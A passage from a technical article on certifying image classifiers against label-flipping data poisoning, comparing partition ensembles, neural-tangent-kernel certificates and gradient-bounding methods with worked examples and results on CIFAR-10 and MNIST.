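"Cat" wins by two votes to one. The black-box certificate is (2 − 1)/2, which rounds down to 0, so it does not cover even one flipped label. Making "dog" win takes at least seven flips, which change model 1's vote to "dog". Making "truck" win takes ten, four for model 1 and six for model 3. The white-box certificate is therefore 6.

The attack that needs the fewest flips sometimes changes a vote to a class that does not end up winning, so the search must include such changes. For example, if "dog" had the smallest index, the attacker could use four flips to change model 1's vote to "truck". Each class would then have one vote and "dog" would win the tie, so the certificate would be 3.

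With many base models, checking every combination of votes would take far too long. EnsembleCert instead considers one rival class at a time and asks for the cheapest way to close its gap with the current winner. Each base model offers a few options:

- leaving its vote alone costs nothing and closes nothing;
- moving a vote from the winner to the rival closes the gap by two;
- moving a vote from the winner to whichever class is cheapest closes it by one;
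- moving a vote from a third class to the rival also closes it by one.

The attacker picks one option per base model and must close the vote gap, plus one more vote if the current winner would win a tie. This is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, which involves choosing one item from each of several groups to get the best total value within a limit. Standard dynamic programming solves it in time proportional to k² for each rival class.

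In this search, the rival has to overtake only the current winner, not every other class. If a third class ends up in the lead, the attack has still changed the prediction, and the search for that third class will find an attack that is no larger. The minimum over all rivals is therefore exact if the flip counts are exact.

If every change of vote takes one flip, the certificate matches the black-box one, so looking inside the base models never gives a smaller guarantee. Looking inside also removes the ceiling of k/2. The number of partitions determines the scheme's maximum robustness only when the certificate relies on votes alone. Gosch and colleagues state this limit without that condition.

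### Counting the necessary flips in a very wide network

Computing the flip counts for an ordinary neural network is difficult because each set of flipped labels leads to a different trained network. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid retraining by using infinitely wide networks, which behave like kernel methods, a simpler kind of model.

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The neural tangent kernel is large when a training step on one input would also change the network's output on the other. Formally, it is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at the two inputs, averaged over random starting weights. As a network becomes wider, training it becomes equivalent to fitting a support vector machine (SVM) or kernel ridge regression with this kernel, depending on the loss function.

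Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2025) had already used this equivalence to compute exact certificates in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. Their method, LabelCert, searches over the attacker's labels and the resulting trained model together, but it can handle only a few hundred training examples.

ScaLabelCert, the new method, simplifies the trained model. With labels of +1 and −1, an SVM predicts the sign of

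Σ αᵢ × yᵢ × Qᵢ,

where yᵢ is the label of training example i, Qᵢ is its similarity to the test input, and αᵢ is a weight that training sets between 0 and an upper limit u. A small u means strong regularisation, which limits how closely the model can fit individual examples.

A training example's total is the sum of the absolute values of its similarities to all the training examples, including itself. If u is at most 1 divided by the largest total, training sets every weight to u, whatever the labels are. This is because the slope of the training objective with respect to any weight is at most u times the largest total, minus 1, which is never positive, so raising a weight never increases the objective.

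The prediction is then a vote among the training examples, weighted by their similarity to the test input, much like a nearest-neighbour vote. An attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the winning side. Suppose six training examples contribute 6, 5, 4, 2, −1 and −2 to that side, for a total of 14. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so the attacker needs to flip contributions that add up to more than 7. The largest is only 6, but the two largest add up to 11, so the attack takes two flips and the certificate covers one flip. The defender only has to sort the contributions, which is quick even for 50,000 examples.

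With more than two classes, each class has its own score, and a similar greedy rule still gives an exact certificate for a single model. EnsembleCert needs the number of flips that makes a base model choose one *particular* class over all the others, which is harder to compute. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound on this number. The lower bound is enough for a valid certificate, and the two bounds are almost equal in their experiments.

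Kernel ridge regression also predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels, and its weights don't depend on the labels, so the greedy rule works for any value of the regularisation parameter λ. However, computing the weights requires a matrix of similarities between every pair of training examples. For an undivided CIFAR-10 this matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues used regression on the full-sized benchmarks only with partitions.

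### Few partitions against many

The experiments reused SS-DPA's feature extractors. With strongly regularised kernel regression as the base learner, the median certificate was larger with few partitions.

| Data set | λ | Partitions k | Labels per base model n | Median certificate (flips) | Black-box ceiling k/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 5,000 | 219 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 173 | 500 |
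| MNIST | 0.1 | 12 | 5,000 | 356 | 6 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1,200 | 50 | 82 | 600 |

On CIFAR-10, ten base models certified 26.5% more flips than 1,000 base models did, although a black-box certificate could certify at most five flips with the same ten models. With SVMs, the median on CIFAR-10 hardly changed as k grew, until the partitions were so small that the white-box and black-box certificates coincided. On MNIST, the median dropped sharply at first and then levelled off.

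Across several data sets and kinds of base model, a single model trained on all the labels had higher certified accuracy than partitioned ensembles of the same kind. On CIFAR-10, a single SVM still certified some test images against 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels, which is twice the most that a black-box certificate can guarantee with 1,000 partitions. In distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, a single regression model kept nearly 80% certified accuracy at an attack size where the best ensemble had dropped to zero.

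Suppose an attacker can overturn any model by flipping 2% of its training labels, and the base models always agree. Overturning a single model trained on 50,000 labels then takes 1,000 flips. With ten partitions, the attacker has to change six base models at 100 flips each, which takes 600 flips. With 100 partitions it takes 51 × 10 = 510, and with 1,000 it takes 501 × 1 = 501. Partitioning roughly halves the number of flips needed because the attacker can ignore nearly half of the partitions. In practice, base models trained on few labels also disagree more often, which reduces the number further.

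But by the same arithmetic, very small partitions can make the attack harder, though only if the base learner is very data-efficient. With 5,000 partitions of ten labels each, 2% of a partition is a fifth of a label, but the attacker still has to flip a whole one. If the base models still agreed when trained on just ten labels each, the attacker would need 2,501 flips.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues report clean accuracy only in graphs. They tested SVMs on CIFAR-10 at many values of u and describe accuracy under the required strong regularisation as competitive. They did not run this test on MNIST or on the regression models behind the medians in the table.

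### Does this show that heavy partitioning is unnecessary?

The highest medians still come from using many partitions. On CIFAR-10, SS-DPA's median was 392 flips, well above 219, with 1,000 partitions, the same kind of features and only a black-box certificate. On MNIST, SS-DPA reached 485 flips with 1,200 partitions and 645 with 3,000, compared with 356 for EnsembleCert with 12.

The gap is larger than it looks because the median is defined differently in each case. Levine and Feizi calculated it over all test inputs, whereas Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculated it over only the correctly classified ones. If clean accuracy were 80%, the latter median would be the attack size at which certified accuracy is 40%, rather than 50%. However, their workshop poster, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Against Label Poisoning*,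 defines the median over all test samples. Under either definition, 219 is below 392.

On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues' base learner is also similar to SS-DPA's. Their infinitely wide network has one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, so its kernel is essentially the dot product of two feature vectors. This makes it a linear classifier on SimCLR features, like SS-DPA's, but trained differently. At k = 1,000, its median of 173 corresponds to a vote margin of about 0.35, compared with 0.78 for SS-DPA. It is thus much less data-efficient with 50 labels, which makes heavy partitioning look worse than it has to be.

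Part of the problem may be that λ was the same for every partition size. Ridge regression adds a penalty, weighted by λ, to an error summed over the training examples, so the same λ counts 100 times as heavily with 50 labels as with 5,000. A fairer test would choose the best λ for each number of partitions, without using the labels the certificate protects.

Strong regularisation also pushes the model towards adding up similarities, so a class with more examples gets a higher score. Suppose a test image has a similarity of 0.9 to images of its own class and 0.7 to those of another. If a partition contains five images of the right class and seven of the wrong one, the wrong class wins by 4.9 to 4.5. With 500 and 520 images, the right class wins by 450 to 364. Chance differences in class size are proportionally much larger when n = 50, so they could account for some of the decline. Averaging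 the similarities within each class, as prototype classifiers do, might reduce it.

The results show that, for a given learner, the best number of partitions depends on the certificate. For a strongly regularised learner, a black-box certificate guarantees almost no robustness for a small ensemble that can provably withstand hundreds of flips. A decisive test of heavy partitioning would apply white-box certificates to SS-DPA's linear classifiers, using from one to several thousand partitions.

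### Weak regularisation and other limits

The advantage of few partitions disappears under weak regularisation. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.01, the median certificate grew almost in proportion to the number of partitions. The trend reversed somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. A weakly regularised model can fit individual labels closely, so a few label flips may change its prediction even when its partition is large. White-box certificates add little in this case, because the black-box assumption is nearly true.

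*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives examples of such fragile predictions, in which changing one or two training labels is enough to change a linear classifier's answer for a handwritten digit.

The guarantee is exact only for networks of infinite width. If a real network's narrowest layer has width w, the network's output differs from the kernel method's by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, with high probability. Ignoring the constant, this bound shrinks slowly, from about 0.22 at a width of 1,000 to 0.014 at a million. A defender can avoid the problem by deploying the kernel method itself, for which the certificate needs no approximation.

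Certification also takes much longer than counting votes, and the time grows with the number of partitions. On CIFAR-10, the average time per test image rose from about five seconds with 50 partitions to just under two minutes with 500. At those rates, all 10,000 test images would take roughly 14 hours and two weeks. On MNIST, the time ranged from eight seconds to about four minutes per image.

The experiments, like SS-DPA, assume that the attacker can change only labels. EnsembleCert's search could also use counts of other changes, such as the number of images an attacker must slightly alter, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that nobody has an efficient way to compute these counts for the base models.

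The similarity-weighted vote looks easier to extend to general poisoning if the features come from a trusted outside source. If no similarity can exceed 1 in absolute value, inserting or deleting one example changes the gap between two class scores by at most 1, so a prediction with a gap of 300 could withstand at least 299 insertions or deletions. This reasoning is close to that behind nearest-neighbour certificates, and it needs no partitions.

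### Bounding the training process itself

Another approach certifies an ordinary finite-width network by following its training step by step. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) introduced the version that Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested, and *Abstract Gradient Training* later extended it.

The defender starts from fixed initial weights and, at each training step, computes limits on every weight that hold under any allowed attack. After the last step, these limits give lower and upper bounds on the network's score for each class on a test input. If the predicted class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound, no allowed attack can change the prediction.

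The limits on each weight widen as training proceeds. Suppose a model trains on all 100 of its examples at every step with a learning rate of 0.1, and clips each example's gradient to between −1 and 1. One poisoned example can change the average gradient by at most 2/100, and therefore a weight by at most 0.002 per step. Over 500 steps, that adds up to as much as 1 in either direction. The limits widen further because uncertainty in the weights makes the gradients of the clean examples uncertain too. The true effect of one poisoned example may be far smaller, because no single attack can push every weight to its limit at every step.

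The resulting certificates are sound but incomplete, so they never certify a vulnerable prediction but may fail to certify a safe one. In return, *Abstract Gradient Training* covers more attacks than ScaLabelCert. It handles inserted and deleted examples as well as small changes to existing ones, and the defender doesn't have to train an ensemble.

So far the guarantees have been weak. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the limits can become too wide to be useful within a few training iterations, especially with more than two classes, and that researchers had tested the method only on small fully connected networks. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, they used it to certify one linear layer trained on SimCLR features for just two epochs. ScaLabelCert certified more test images at every gradient clipping level they tried, but they kept the other settings from Sosnin and colleagues' code,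 so careful tuning might narrow the gap. On MNIST, *Abstract Gradient Training* also gave weaker guarantees than SS-DPA.

*Abstract Gradient Training* can make its calculations tighter by replacing its simple intervals with mixed-integer programming, a general optimisation technique whose running time can grow exponentially with problem size. An earlier method using this technique covered only a single training iteration. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses it to certify unmodified training procedures soundly and completely, so in principle it certifies every safe prediction.

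Bounding the training process can also supply the flip counts for an ensemble. The defender raises the number of allowed flips until the method can no longer certify a base model's prediction. Changing that model's vote to any other class takes at least that many flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues did this for linear base models on CIFAR-10. The repeated calculations limited them to a few partitions, but certified accuracy was substantially higher than with SS-DPA's black-box certificate for the same ensembles.

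Ooi combined the two approaches in 2025 by adding the robustness of individual base models to the optimisation program for whole batches of test images. Training base models to be easier to certify can reduce their accuracy, and Ooi proposed a hybrid ensemble to improve this trade-off. It resembles the trade-off between the number of partitions and accuracy, but the accuracy loss comes from the training procedure instead of from smaller partitions.
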